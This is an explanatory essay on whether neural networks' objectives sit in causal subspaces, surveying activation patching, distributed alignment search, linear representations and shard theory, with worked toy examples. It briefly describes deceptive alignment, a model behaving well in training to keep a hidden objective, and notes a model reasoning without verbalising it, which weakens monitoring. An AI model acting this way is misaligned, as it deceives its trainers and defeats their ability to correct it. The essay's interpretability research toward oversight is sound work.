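# Do task objectives correspond to identifiable causal subspaces inside neural networks?

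## What it means for an objective to sit in a subspace

A neural network represents an input, such as an image, a sentence or the state of a game, as numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer combines its numbers using multipliers called weights, and the last layer produces an output, such as the next word or the next move. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on some measure. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it from the network's internal numbers.

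An objective is one thing researchers would like to find in a subspace. Suppose an agent steers toward cheese in a maze, and one identifiable part of its internal state holds "cheese" as the target. An observer could then read the target from that part, and could perhaps write "gem" into it and watch the agent steer just as competently toward a gem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes this kind of search, in which researchers start from a concept and look for the part that carries it, from reverse engineering, in which they take the network apart and then work out what each piece does. Starting from the concept is quicker, but the search may well return a candidate even if no part of the network carries that concept.

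### Four things called an objective

The *training loss* is the score that the training procedure reduces (for an agent trained by reward, the procedure increases the reward instead). It is part of the procedure, not the network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because somebody designed it to, but doesn't search for ways to do so. Similarly, a network can score well on a loss without containing anything that corresponds to it.

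An *in-context task* is one given to a language model in its prompt, as an instruction or a few worked examples. The same model can translate in one conversation and sort a list in the next with its weights unchanged, so the difference between the two tasks must appear in the intermediate numbers it computes. In-context tasks are therefore the most convenient case to study, though they may not be the most representative.

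The *internal objective* is the criterion a network's action-selecting machinery uses to choose what to do. That machinery might be an explicit search or a set of rules of thumb. Under this definition, even a thermostat's set temperature counts as an objective. Hubinger and colleagues use a stricter notion, the mesa-objective, which exists only where a network searches over possible outputs and scores them with an explicitly represented function. Researchers can use the looser definition without first proving that a network searches, but it leaves the boundary of the criterion unclear. An agent needs the cheese's location to reach the cheese, and the definition does not settle whether that location is part of the criterion or a fact to which the agent applies it.

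In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe a goal as something that controls behaviour and combines flexibly with knowledge of the world. Psychologists test for this combination by moving the water in a maze and seeing whether a rat stops going to the old spot. A rat acting only from habit keeps going there. By that standard, the choice of target is the objective and the target's location is knowledge.

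The last kind of goal is the *attributed goal*, which an observer infers from behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues define it as whatever a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a reward function from actions, would recover. Everything has an attributed goal in this sense, even the bottle cap, whose goal is to behave as it does. Behaviour also doesn't determine the exact values of a utility function. Abel and Ho recall the classical result that preferences fix a utility function only up to rescaling and shifting, so *u* and 2*u* + 3 express the same preferences.

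An agent's behaviour in training may not be enough to identify its goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there, so the agent's behaviour in those mazes cannot distinguish the two goals. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) states the general point that a network's own objective has to agree with the training criterion only on the training data. In this example, a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors would distinguish the goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) grant that an observer who can design environments freely could in principle identify an agent's goal from behaviour, provided that the agent acts optimally, sees everything and generalises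 perfectly. They think it unlikely that language-model agents meet those conditions.

Their own experiment suggests why. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an openly downloadable OpenAI model, to walk to a goal square on a grid. When they placed a useless key on the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. The researchers conjecture that associations from training, where keys usually mean progress in a game, compete with the task in the prompt. Failure is also ambiguous. When the researchers decoded a map of the grid from the model's internal numbers, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which suggests that the model had an inaccurate map rather than no goal.

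A model that has its own objective and can tell that it is in training might behave well so that training doesn't change that objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* uses the usual name for this, deceptive alignment. Reading what a model writes while it reasons offers some protection, though perhaps less and less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to inspect internal activations directly.

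### Activations, directions and subspaces

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes internally on one input, usually at a single layer. Each number is the value of one neuron. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its own output to it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

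Three entries are enough to show the idea. Take an invented agent that can go left or right, with an activation (*t*, *c*, *g*). The number *t* is 1 when the agent's target is the cheese and −1 when it is the gem. The numbers *c* and *g* give the sides on which the cheese and the gem lie, −1 for left and 1 for right. The next layer computes

*y* = ½(1 + *t*)*c* + ½(1 − *t*)*g*

and the agent goes right if *y* is positive, left if it is negative. With the cheese on the left, the gem on the right and the cheese as target, the activation is (1, −1, 1), *y* is −1, and the agent goes left. Now overwrite the first number with −1 and leave the others alone. The activation becomes (−1, −1, 1), *y* comes out at 1, and the agent goes right, to the gem.

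Overwriting the second number instead gives (1, 1, 1), and again *y* is 1 and the agent goes right. But the agent's target is still the cheese, and the edit has only given it a false record of where the cheese is. The two edits have the same effect in this maze, but not in one where the cheese is on the right and the gem is on the left. There, setting *t* to −1 sends the agent left, while setting *c* to 1 changes nothing. To show that an edit swapped the objective, researchers therefore have to test it in different surroundings, because an edit that works in one maze may only have changed a belief or pushed the agent to one side.

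There is little reason to expect a real network to dedicate a neuron to the target. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with all the weight matrices that read from or write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. The relevant unit is therefore a *direction*, which is a weighted combination of neurons, or a *subspace*, which is the set of all weighted sums of one or more directions. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers can test neurons one at a time, but need an additional tool, such as a classifier, to find a direction that doesn't align with a single neuron.

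Suppose the invented agent mixes its first two quantities. Its activation is (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃), the target is *t* = 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂, the cheese's side is *c* = −0.8*x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂, and the gem's side is *g* = *x*₃. The target now lies along the direction *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. The *projection* of an activation onto *u* is the part of the activation that lies along *u*. It equals *u* multiplied by the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries.

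The base run is the maze from before, with activation *b* = (1.4, 0.2, 1) and projection (0.6, 0.8, 0). In the source run, the target is the gem, the cheese is on the right and the gem is on the left, which gives *s* = (−1.4, −0.2, −1) and projection (−0.6, −0.8, 0). Replacing the base's projection with the source's gives (0.2, −1.4, 1). This decodes to *t* = −1, *c* = −1 and *g* = 1, which is the old maze with the new target, and the agent goes right. It went left in both original runs, for the cheese in the base and for the gem in the source, so copying the entire source activation would have produced left again.

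This operation is an *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching. For a subspace with several directions, the formula is *b* − *Pb* + *Ps*, where the matrix *P* projects onto the subspace. The toy example favors the method because the arithmetic after the edit is simple and known. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues against reading too much into the fact that layers add their outputs together. Later layers respond to an edit in non-linear ways, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that a change at one layer will have a predictable effect on the next, and subspace methods have to be justified by their results.

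### Five tests

Philosophers and interpretability researchers have proposed criteria for representations in general that can also be applied to a subspace thought to hold an objective. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires that a pattern of activations carry information about a property, that removing the information harm performance, and that patching in the information from another input predictably lead the model to mistake one case for another. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the last requirement, misrepresentation, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. Whether or not representations in general must meet the patching requirement, it seems indispensable for objectives, because swapping is most of what people hope to do with an objective once they have found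 it. Separate tests are needed to show that the subspace is specific to the objective and that no other subspace would serve as well.

A subspace is *readable*, or decodable, if a probe can recover the objective from it. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property from activations. In the toy case, a linear probe would recover *t* perfectly. It would also do so, misleadingly, from *c* if the cheese in its training data was on the left whenever it was the target and on the right otherwise. Even when a probe reads the objective itself, the network may not use that information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish between carrying useful information, carrying it in a usable format, and actually using it. The retina's output, for example, contains an object's identity, but in a form that needs much further processing. A system can also carry useful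 information in a usable format without ever using it.

A test of *sufficiency* checks whether changing the contents of the subspace changes what the model pursues. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give an example with factual recall, in which a researcher saves some activations from a run on "The Louvre is in", inserts them into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether the answer moves from Rome toward Paris. What the experiment can detect depends on the pair of inputs. Activations from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would show where the model represents the prompt's language, but might leave factual recall unchanged. Mueller and colleagues measure the result as an indirect effect, which is the output score in the normal run minus the score after the intervention. For the swap of targets above, that is −1 − 1 = −2.

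Readability and sufficiency can part company in practice. On 11×11 grids, Arghal and colleagues' better probe named the contents of a cell correctly 75.7% of the time, against 39.1% for a linear one. Yet when they patched in activations from grids with the agent or the goal square moved, GPT-OSS-20B's choice of action changed only if they patched all layers at once. Patching single layers at the positions where they had trained the probes had no effect. (The location of a goal square is, strictly, knowledge rather than objective, so the result bears on the methods more than on where objectives sit.)

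*Necessity* means that removing the subspace's contents should stop the agent from pursuing the objective. Subtracting the projection from *b* leaves (0.8, −0.6, 1), where *t* and *y* are both 0, and the agent has no preference between left and right. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other. If two components each suffice for a behaviour, disabling only one changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. Both look insufficient if the behaviour needs them together, because restoring only one does nothing.

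A subspace is *specific* if editing it changes the objective and leaves everything else as it was. If an experimenter had overwritten only *x*₁ in the base activation with its value from the source, the target would have gone to −0.68, most of the way to the gem, but *c* would have gone from −1 to 1.24, putting the cheese on the wrong side. The agent would still have gone right, so its move alone would not distinguish this edit from one that changed only the target.

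*Uniqueness* means that no other subspace works as well. Some alternatives are harmless. Adding an unused direction to a good subspace makes a larger one that works equally well, and a layer may simply pass on what an earlier layer computed. An alternative is a problem when it implies a different account of how the network chooses. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use a model's refusal of harmful requests to show how easily such claims go beyond the evidence. A successful intervention shows that intervening at that place changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the place is *the* refusal mechanism. They also annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their methods could support.

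### Findable or unique

"Identifiable" has two meanings, and the difference matters for the whole dispute. In ordinary use, an objective is identifiable if some procedure can locate a subspace that passes the tests of reading, swapping, removal and specificity. In statistics, the word means that the evidence allows only one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply the statistical sense to interpretability, and in very small networks they found several subspaces that passed the same causal test perfectly. Joshi and colleagues use a weaker version, in which evidence may identify a class of explanations but not which member is correct. In both versions, uniqueness depends on assumptions as well as data. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out such assumptions.

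There are three competing views of how a network represents an objective. The first is that the objective is a variable held in a subspace, and that methods such as distributed alignment search, which learns the subspace by gradient descent, can find it and swap it. On this view, some modest subspace will pass all five tests. The second is that the objective is spread over many mechanisms, and no single subspace carries it. Probes may still read it, but swaps and removals in any one place should work partially or not at all. The third is that the network's internals do not determine a single answer, because incompatible accounts of the same network can fit all the evidence equally well. In that case, swaps may succeed consistently, and the ambiguity will appear only when someone looks for another account that fits equally well.

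## The case that an objective is a variable held in a subspace

An agent might fetch either a key or a gem from a maze, depending on its instructions. As with in-context tasks, the weights stay the same, so the difference between the two tasks must appear in the activations. All sides agree on this. The first view adds that the difference is a single variable that lies in a linear subspace. On this view, the variable has the same meaning in every maze, and one shared mechanism reads it.

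The main argument for a single variable is that it lets a network reuse one procedure for many goals. An agent could learn one procedure for fetching keys and another for fetching gems, but it would then have to learn to get around walls twice. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) expects training to favour compact procedures. A system that meets many kinds of problem can be more compact if it has one search process that accepts a wide range of goals. Even a system with a single fixed goal could benefit. When planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to plan a drive to Sacramento first, and one route-finder can do both if the destination is an input. This makes a variable for the current goal likely, though training doesn't always find the compact solution.

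### Retargeting the search

In an earlier post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth built a proposal on this idea and called it "Just Retarget the Search". Researchers would find the network's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, perhaps what the user intends, then find the search process and set its target to that concept. If this worked, the objective produced by training wouldn't matter, because they would overwrite it. They would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth would hesitate to use the method on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic.

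The proposal assumes that the network has a usable concept of the target and that its search will accept a new target. A commenter on the post doubted the second assumption and pointed to Stockfish, a chess engine whose search relies on rules of thumb that are useful only for winning. If the goal were to collect pawns instead, its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Wentworth replied to a similar objection that many rules of thumb depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination.

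Both sides can accept that there is a target variable, but they disagree about how competent the agent would be after someone changed it. An agent trained to fetch both keys and gems already has the rules of thumb it needs for each, but it may have none for fetching a coin. So successfully swapping one familiar goal for another, which is what most experiments attempt, would not show that researchers could give the agent an unfamiliar one.

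Wentworth also explained that he would retarget only the outermost search and let the process set its own subgoals. This makes the experimenter's job harder, because an agent that needs a key to open a door may temporarily have "key" as its target. Overwriting "key" with "gem" would then change only a subgoal, and the agent might still go back to the door afterwards.

### Why a linear subspace

The other half of the view comes from the linear representation hypothesis, according to which networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Its popularity is recent: Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. One formal version, in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), treats an activation as a sum of vectors, one for each concept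 it encodes. The maze agent's activation might then be

*h* = *v*(target is key) + *v*(key on left) + *v*(gem on right).

Subtracting the first vector and adding *v*(target is gem) changes the target. The difference between those two vectors is the same in every maze, so one direction is enough to swap them. With *n* possible targets, *n* − 1 directions are always enough.

*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) uses the name "linear subspace hypothesis" for a stronger claim, that some linear subspace contains *all* the information about a concept. For an objective, this can hardly be literally true once the agent has chosen a step, because the step can also reveal the target. If the key is on the left and the gem is on the right, a step to the left shows that the target is the key. The first view needs only the weaker claim that the network takes its target only from that subspace.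 People use the same name for both claims and for several others, so *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims.

In a well-known example, a network trained on records of the board game Othello represents the board linearly, but in terms a human wouldn't try first. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for black and white pieces in its activations were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "mine" and "yours" were right 99% of the time. Similarly, if an agent's network encodes its target as "the nearer object" or "the farther object", a researcher looking for "key" or "gem" might wrongly conclude that the target isn't linear.

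The hypothesis is false if it means that networks represent *every* feature as a direction. For instance, language models represent the days of the week in a circle. This exception barely weakens the first view, because a circle lies in a plane and an experimenter can swap the whole plane. A more serious exception is a type of recurrent network (one that carries a running state from each token to the next) in which the representations of different positions are nested like the layers of an onion. These positions share the same directions, so no position has its own subspace.

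The weaker claim that networks represent *some* features as directions is hard to refute, so Lee and colleagues want anyone making it to specify the model, layer, feature and inputs, and whether the claim concerns how the network forms the representation or how it uses it. Their long list of features with linear representations includes refusal and sycophancy but no target that an agent steers toward, so applying the hypothesis to objectives is an extrapolation. They also describe a study that found linear relations for facts that are frequent in the training data, such as countries' capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies' chief executives. If objectives follow the same pattern, networks might represent common instructions linearly but not unusual ones.

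Arghal and colleagues' tests of a language-model agent on grids give another reason for caution. The agent encoded its own position and the goal's location non-linearly. After it had reasoned about its move, its activations had shifted from spatial information toward the choice of an action, so a goal that can be found before reasoning may be harder to find afterward.

### Causal abstraction

When a direction correlates with the target, researchers still have to show that the network uses it as a target. For that, they need an account of what should happen when they change the direction, and causal abstraction provides one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares studying a neural network to studying the weather or an economy, where people make sense of a huge number of small quantities by grouping them into a few large ones. The theory specifies when such a simplification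 is faithful to the system.

It represents both the network and the simplification as causal models, which consist of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. A simple high-level model of the maze agent has four variables. The *goal* is the key or the gem. The *map* gives the locations of the key, the gem and any walls. The goal and the map determine the *target's location*, and that location and the map determine the *next step*. An intervention sets one variable directly and recomputes the variables that depend on it.

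The high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network if two routes always lead to the same answer. The first is to intervene in the network and translate the result into the high-level model's terms. The second is to translate the input and the intervention first, and then carry out the translated intervention in the high-level model. In symbols, for a network *N*, a high-level model *H*, an input *x* and an intervention *I*,

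τ(*N* with *I*, run on *x*) = *H* with τ(*I*), run on τ(*x*)

where τ is the alignment map that does the translating.

Whether this holds depends on the alignment, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with a tiny network. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons, *h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂, and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. It is correct on all four input combinations.

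If *h*₁ holds the first input and *h*₂ the second, then running the network on (0, 1) with *h*₁ set to its value on (1, 1) should produce "true", as if both inputs were 1. Instead, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "false". This happens only because we assumed that each variable sits in a single neuron. If we rotate the two neurons' values by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are exactly *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the same swap works perfectly. An experimenter who tested only individual neurons would wrongly reject the high-level model.

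### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, finds the rotation by gradient descent. The experimenter writes down a high-level model and chooses one of its variables, say the goal. Each training example has a base input, a source input and a label. The label is what the high-level model does on the base input when the chosen variable takes the value it has on the source input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as freezing the environment, changing the variable and letting the high-level model generate the new behaviour.

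Next comes the swap. DAS rotates both activations, replaces *k* of the base's new coordinates with the source's, and rotates the result back. If the columns of a matrix *P* are the *k* directions that these coordinates measure, the new activation is

*h*_new = *h*_base + *PP*ᵀ(*h*_source − *h*_base).

The bracket contains everything that differs between the two runs. Multiplying by *P*ᵀ measures how much of that difference lies along each of the *k* directions, and multiplying by *P* turns those *k* numbers back into a vector, which is added to the base. (*PP*ᵀ is the projection that the previous section wrote as *P*.)

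The network finishes its computation from the new activation and gives the label a probability *p*. The loss for that example is −log *p*, which is close to 0 when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0. Gradient descent adjusts *P* to reduce the total loss over many thousands of examples. The network's weights stay frozen, so training changes only which subspace the experimenter intervenes on.

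The invented agent from the previous section can illustrate one step of this, with a key in place of the cheese. Its target is represented along *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). In the base run, it seeks the key on its left, with activation (1.4, 0.2, 1). In the source run, it is in the same maze but seeks the gem on its right, with activation (0.2, −1.4, 1). The label is "right". Suppose the agent goes right with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−*y*), where *y* is the number it computes from the activation.

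If *P* is the first neuron alone, the swap gives (0.2, 0.2, 1), *y* is about 0.33 and the loss is about 0.54. If *P* is *u*, the swap gives (0.2, −1.4, 1), *y* is 1 and the loss is about 0.31. Training therefore moves *P* from the first neuron toward *u*. If this were the only example, *P* wouldn't stop exactly at *u*, because tilting it slightly toward the third neuron, which records the gem's side, can lower the loss further by exaggerating how far to the right the gem is. The same tilt raises the loss in a maze with the gem on the left, so training on a varied set of examples removes the advantage of tilting.

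The final score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the label. At 100%, every swap has the predicted effect. The score for a subspace that holds nothing relevant depends on the labels. It is about 50% if there are two equally common labels and the output is unrelated to them.

### Inputs that separate goal from action

A high IIA supports the goal hypothesis only if swapping some other variable would have produced different outputs. The choice of base and source inputs therefore matters as much as the search for the subspace.

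The pair used in the previous section's swap can distinguish swapping the goal from swapping the next step. A key again replaces the cheese. The base agent seeks the key, which is on its left, and the gem is on its right. The source agent seeks the gem, but the two objects have changed places, so it also goes left. Swapping the goal therefore sends the base agent right, whereas swapping the next step changes nothing.

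The pair that most people would try first keeps the maze the same and changes only the instruction, so that the source agent moves right, toward the gem. This pair can't distinguish the goal from the next step, because swapping either would make the agent move right. DAS could reach 100% accuracy on such pairs by finding the command that moves the agent, and an experimenter would mistakenly report that they had found its goal.

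Even when the objects have changed places, the predicted move is "left" whether the swap transfers the target's location or the next step. Adding a wall immediately to the left of the source agent, but not to the base maze, separates these two possibilities. The gem is still on the source agent's left, but the agent's first step is now up, around the wall. The predicted move is then "right" if the swap transfers the goal, "left" if it transfers the target's location, and "up" if it transfers the next step. The table gives the predictions for all three source runs, including those for a subspace that holds the map.

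| Source run (agent seeks the gem) | Goal swapped | Map swapped | Target's location swapped | Next step swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gem left, key right | right | right | left | left |
| Gem right, key left | right | left | right | right |
| Gem left, key right, wall on the left | right | right | left | up |

The map column is a reason to keep the same-maze pair after all. When the objects have changed places, an agent whose goal is the gem and an agent that represents the key in the wrong place both go right. Only the same-maze pair distinguishes them. In an equal mix of the three pairs, a subspace that held only the map would have an IIA of 67%, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that DAS had partly found the goal.

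A subspace that merely pushes the agent to the right would still score 100%, because the predicted move after swapping the goal is "right" in every row. Adding the mirror image of each pair removes this shortcut. Including pairs in which both agents have the same goal also helps, because swapping the goal should then change nothing, however different the mazes are.

### What researchers have found with DAS

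Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a small network that compares two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. A natural high-level model first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. For this model, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, while the best alignment with groups of individual neurons reached only 73%. A model that instead stored the identity of the first object stayed close to 50%.

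The perfect score came from a layer of 16 neurons, with eight dimensions for each of the two variables, so the swaps covered the whole layer. With two dimensions each, the score was still 97%, so the finding doesn't depend on swapping the whole layer. In the second layer the score fell to between 51% and 57%, presumably because the network had already combined the two results.

Their second experiment used BERT, an early language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differ in one word, and some contain a negation. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", but people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The high-level model has one variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. DAS again reached 100%, this time with 256 of the layer's 768 dimensions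 for each variable. (In both experiments, this is the best of three runs, scored on the pairs used to learn the rotation.)

Geiger and colleagues then searched for smaller variables within the subspaces. In BERT, they could split the entailment subspace almost perfectly into a part for each of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. The subspace contained the words themselves, and later layers presumably still had to compute the relation between them. The corresponding split in the first network failed, which suggests that this network did store whether a pair matched. A subspace that seems to represent a goal might likewise just contain a copy of the instruction that the network has not yet interpreted.

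DAS requires the experimenter to choose *k*, and trying every value is impractical in a large model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced the choice with a learned one, in a method called Boundless DAS. After the rotation, coordinate number *i* receives the weight

sigmoid((*i* − *b*₁)/β) × sigmoid((*b*₂ − *i*)/β)

where the sigmoid is the S-shaped function that turned *y* into a probability above. The weight is close to 1 between the boundaries *b*₁ and *b*₂ and close to 0 outside them, and gradient descent can move the boundaries along with the rotation. As training proceeds, β shrinks until each coordinate is either fully in or fully out. Researchers still use both methods: *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, applies them to language models' use of pronouns.

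Wu and colleagues tested Boundless DAS on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. They asked it to say yes only if an amount of money lay between two prices, which it got right 85% of the time. They compared four high-level models:

| Variable that the high-level model contains | Best IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 90% |
| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% |
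| The midpoint between the two prices | 70% |
| The two prices together, as an interval | 72% |

A random rotation gave about 50% for the first two models and about 60% for the others, so the gap between the hypotheses is larger than it looks. The first alignment also held when the prices changed, with an IIA of 95% on an interval it was not trained on. The second held when irrelevant text preceded the question and when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False". These transfer tests matter because a search this flexible can inflate the score. Each variable took up only 5–10% of the available dimensions. Wu and colleagues noted that even a perfect IIA would identify a correct causal structure, but perhaps not the only one.

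The successful variables in Alpaca are results that the model computes on the way to its answer. Of the four variables, the interval is the closest to an objective because it is the criterion the model must use to choose, but it did poorly. This is only weak evidence against the first view, because the interval comes before the amount in the prompt, and Wu and colleagues searched only from the amount onward, apart from one control position just before it. Alpaca may have stored the criterion earlier in the prompt and retrieved it when needed.

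A more recent application has a better design. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They searched for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer, each in a subspace of at most eight dimensions. One of their swaps takes the starting month from "six months after October" and puts it into "two months after April", which should change the answer to December. The answers without the swap are April and June, so copying an answer across could not produce a false success.

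Swapping the starting month at the last token had an IIA of nearly 100% until the middle of layer 18. Immediately afterwards, its IIA dropped by about 80 points and swapping the answer began to work instead, because the network had already used its inputs to compute the answer. If a goal behaves the same way, a search one layer too late will find only the goal's effects.

Feucht and colleagues also swapped the contents of the subspace they had labelled the answer into ordinary addition problems. When the contents came from "six months after August", Llama tended to answer 14, the sum of six and eight (August is the eighth month), and never answered with a month. So the subspace held the sum, which later layers convert to February. The model uses the same addition mechanism for weekdays and hours. On the first view, agents with goals have this sort of architecture, in which one mechanism serves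 several tasks and reads its inputs from small subspaces. But here the inputs are numbers and months, and the task is always addition.

The nearest thing to an objective in this group of experiments is a variable that Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, call the phase. They trained small networks to observe a series of tokens and then produce the same number of tokens in response. Their simplest high-level model keeps a count, and the phase determines whether the next token should raise or lower it. With DAS, the match between networks and high-level models was sometimes very close, sometimes approximate and sometimes absent, and seemingly minor changes to the task could make the difference. Where rotations did badly, Grant and colleagues turned to a broader class of alignment maps. (Non-linear maps are more flexible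 still, at the risk of fitting almost anything.)

The recurrent networks in their study kept a running count, but the shallow transformers recomputed the count from the earlier tokens at every step, which a transformer can do because the whole sequence stays available to it. This weakens the argument that a network with several possible goals must keep track of the current one. A language model whose goal is written in its prompt can go back to the prompt each time it acts. Its goal might then be present only at the tokens of the instruction, and a search at the last token, where the model chooses its action, would find the action "left" but not the goal.

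## The case that objectives are spread over many mechanisms

An agent that fetches either a key or a gem on request has to keep track of the request. But many networks trained by reward never receive requests. They are rewarded for the same thing throughout training and may come to pursue the same thing in every situation. On the second view, such a network may not store a target anywhere. Its behaviour may come from many separate habits, each with its own trigger, and from backup mechanisms that preserve it when researchers disable one part.

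### A goal that never changes

Suppose the invented agent with the cheese and the gem always seeks the cheese. Its target number *t* is always 1, so the formula *y* = ½(1 + *t*)*c* + ½(1 − *t*)*g* simplifies to *y* = *c*. A second agent that always seeks the gem needs only *y* = *g*. The two agents could have the same activations, (*c*, *g*), in every maze and differ only in the weights that the next layer applies to them, which are (1, 0) in the first agent and (0, 1) in the second.

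No interchange intervention on these activations can find the goal. DAS relies on differences between runs, and the cheese agent has the same goal in every run. Copying activations from the gem agent doesn't help, because the two agents have the same activations in the same maze. They first differ at *y*, which is already the decision to go left or right.

The cheese agent might instead keep *t* in its activations as a constant 1. A swap would then leave *t* at 1, as would replacing it with its average over many runs, a common way to remove a component. Setting *t* to −1 would send the agent to the gem only if the network had kept the part of the formula that deals with gems, and training on cheese never rewarded it for keeping that part.

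The argument shows that comparing runs can't reveal a constant goal, but not that the goal is spread out, since two weights determine it in the example. In-context tasks are therefore a poor guide to the objectives that matter most for safety, because a model that hides an objective during training presumably has that objective all the time. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) allows for such cases. It suggests that a single network with no separate planning component could still plan toward goals if it learned to represent outcomes and plans implicitly in its weights and activations.

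Reading a goal directly from a network's weights is difficult. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. Neither kind of probe succeeded. The paper attributes this to the many different sets of weights that can produce the same goal, which leave no common trace for a probe to find.

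Testing each network on examples from both tasks would presumably have revealed which task it had learned. The result therefore supports the narrower conclusion that the weights contained this information in a format the probes couldn't use. For instance, in any network with a hidden layer, reordering the hidden neurons changes the list of weights but not what the network does.

### Many triggers and no slot

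The best-known version of the second view is *shard theory*, a research programme that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started in 2022. They argue that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that an agent doesn't usually come to aim at the reward itself. Each of these computations, or *shards*, becomes active in situations like those where it led to reward before, and pushes the agent toward certain plans. In their standard example, a baby who has enjoyed juice acquires a juice-shard, which influences the baby when juice is around and has little effect otherwise.

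In the maze, training would reward any behavior that gets the agent to the cheese. An agent could collect a lot of cheese by turning toward yellow things, leaving dead ends and going through open doors. Only the first of these habits is related to cheese. Wentworth's argument that one compact search process can serve many goals is weaker here, because an agent with one goal and fairly similar mazes may never need a search process.

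If several mechanisms refer to the cheese, swapping the target in one of them will have a partial effect. Say the gem is on the right, and three mechanisms push the agent left, toward the cheese, with strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so that *y* is −1. Redirecting the strongest mechanism to the gem gives 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0, and the agent has no preference. Redirecting the two strongest gives 0.6, and it goes right. But redirecting those two does nothing in a maze where only the weakest is active.

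A large enough subspace could cover all three mechanisms, and swapping its contents would then redirect the agent completely. That result would be weak evidence against shard theory, because a large subspace can hold several unrelated triggers as easily as one variable. A small subspace that also works in unfamiliar mazes, where different habits should be active, would be much stronger evidence for the first view.

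*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* recommends judging the theory's related claims separately, which is useful because some of them fit the first view rather well. Shard theorists expect most shards to concern concepts in the agent's model of the world, such as juice, and a network may well represent such a concept as a direction. They also describe shards as bidding to influence a planner. If all the bids go to one planner, the winning plan or target might be a variable that researchers could find and swap, even though many mechanisms had produced it. Finally, they expect the shards that plan ahead to gain control over time, so a very capable agent might be closer to having a single goal than a simple agent is.

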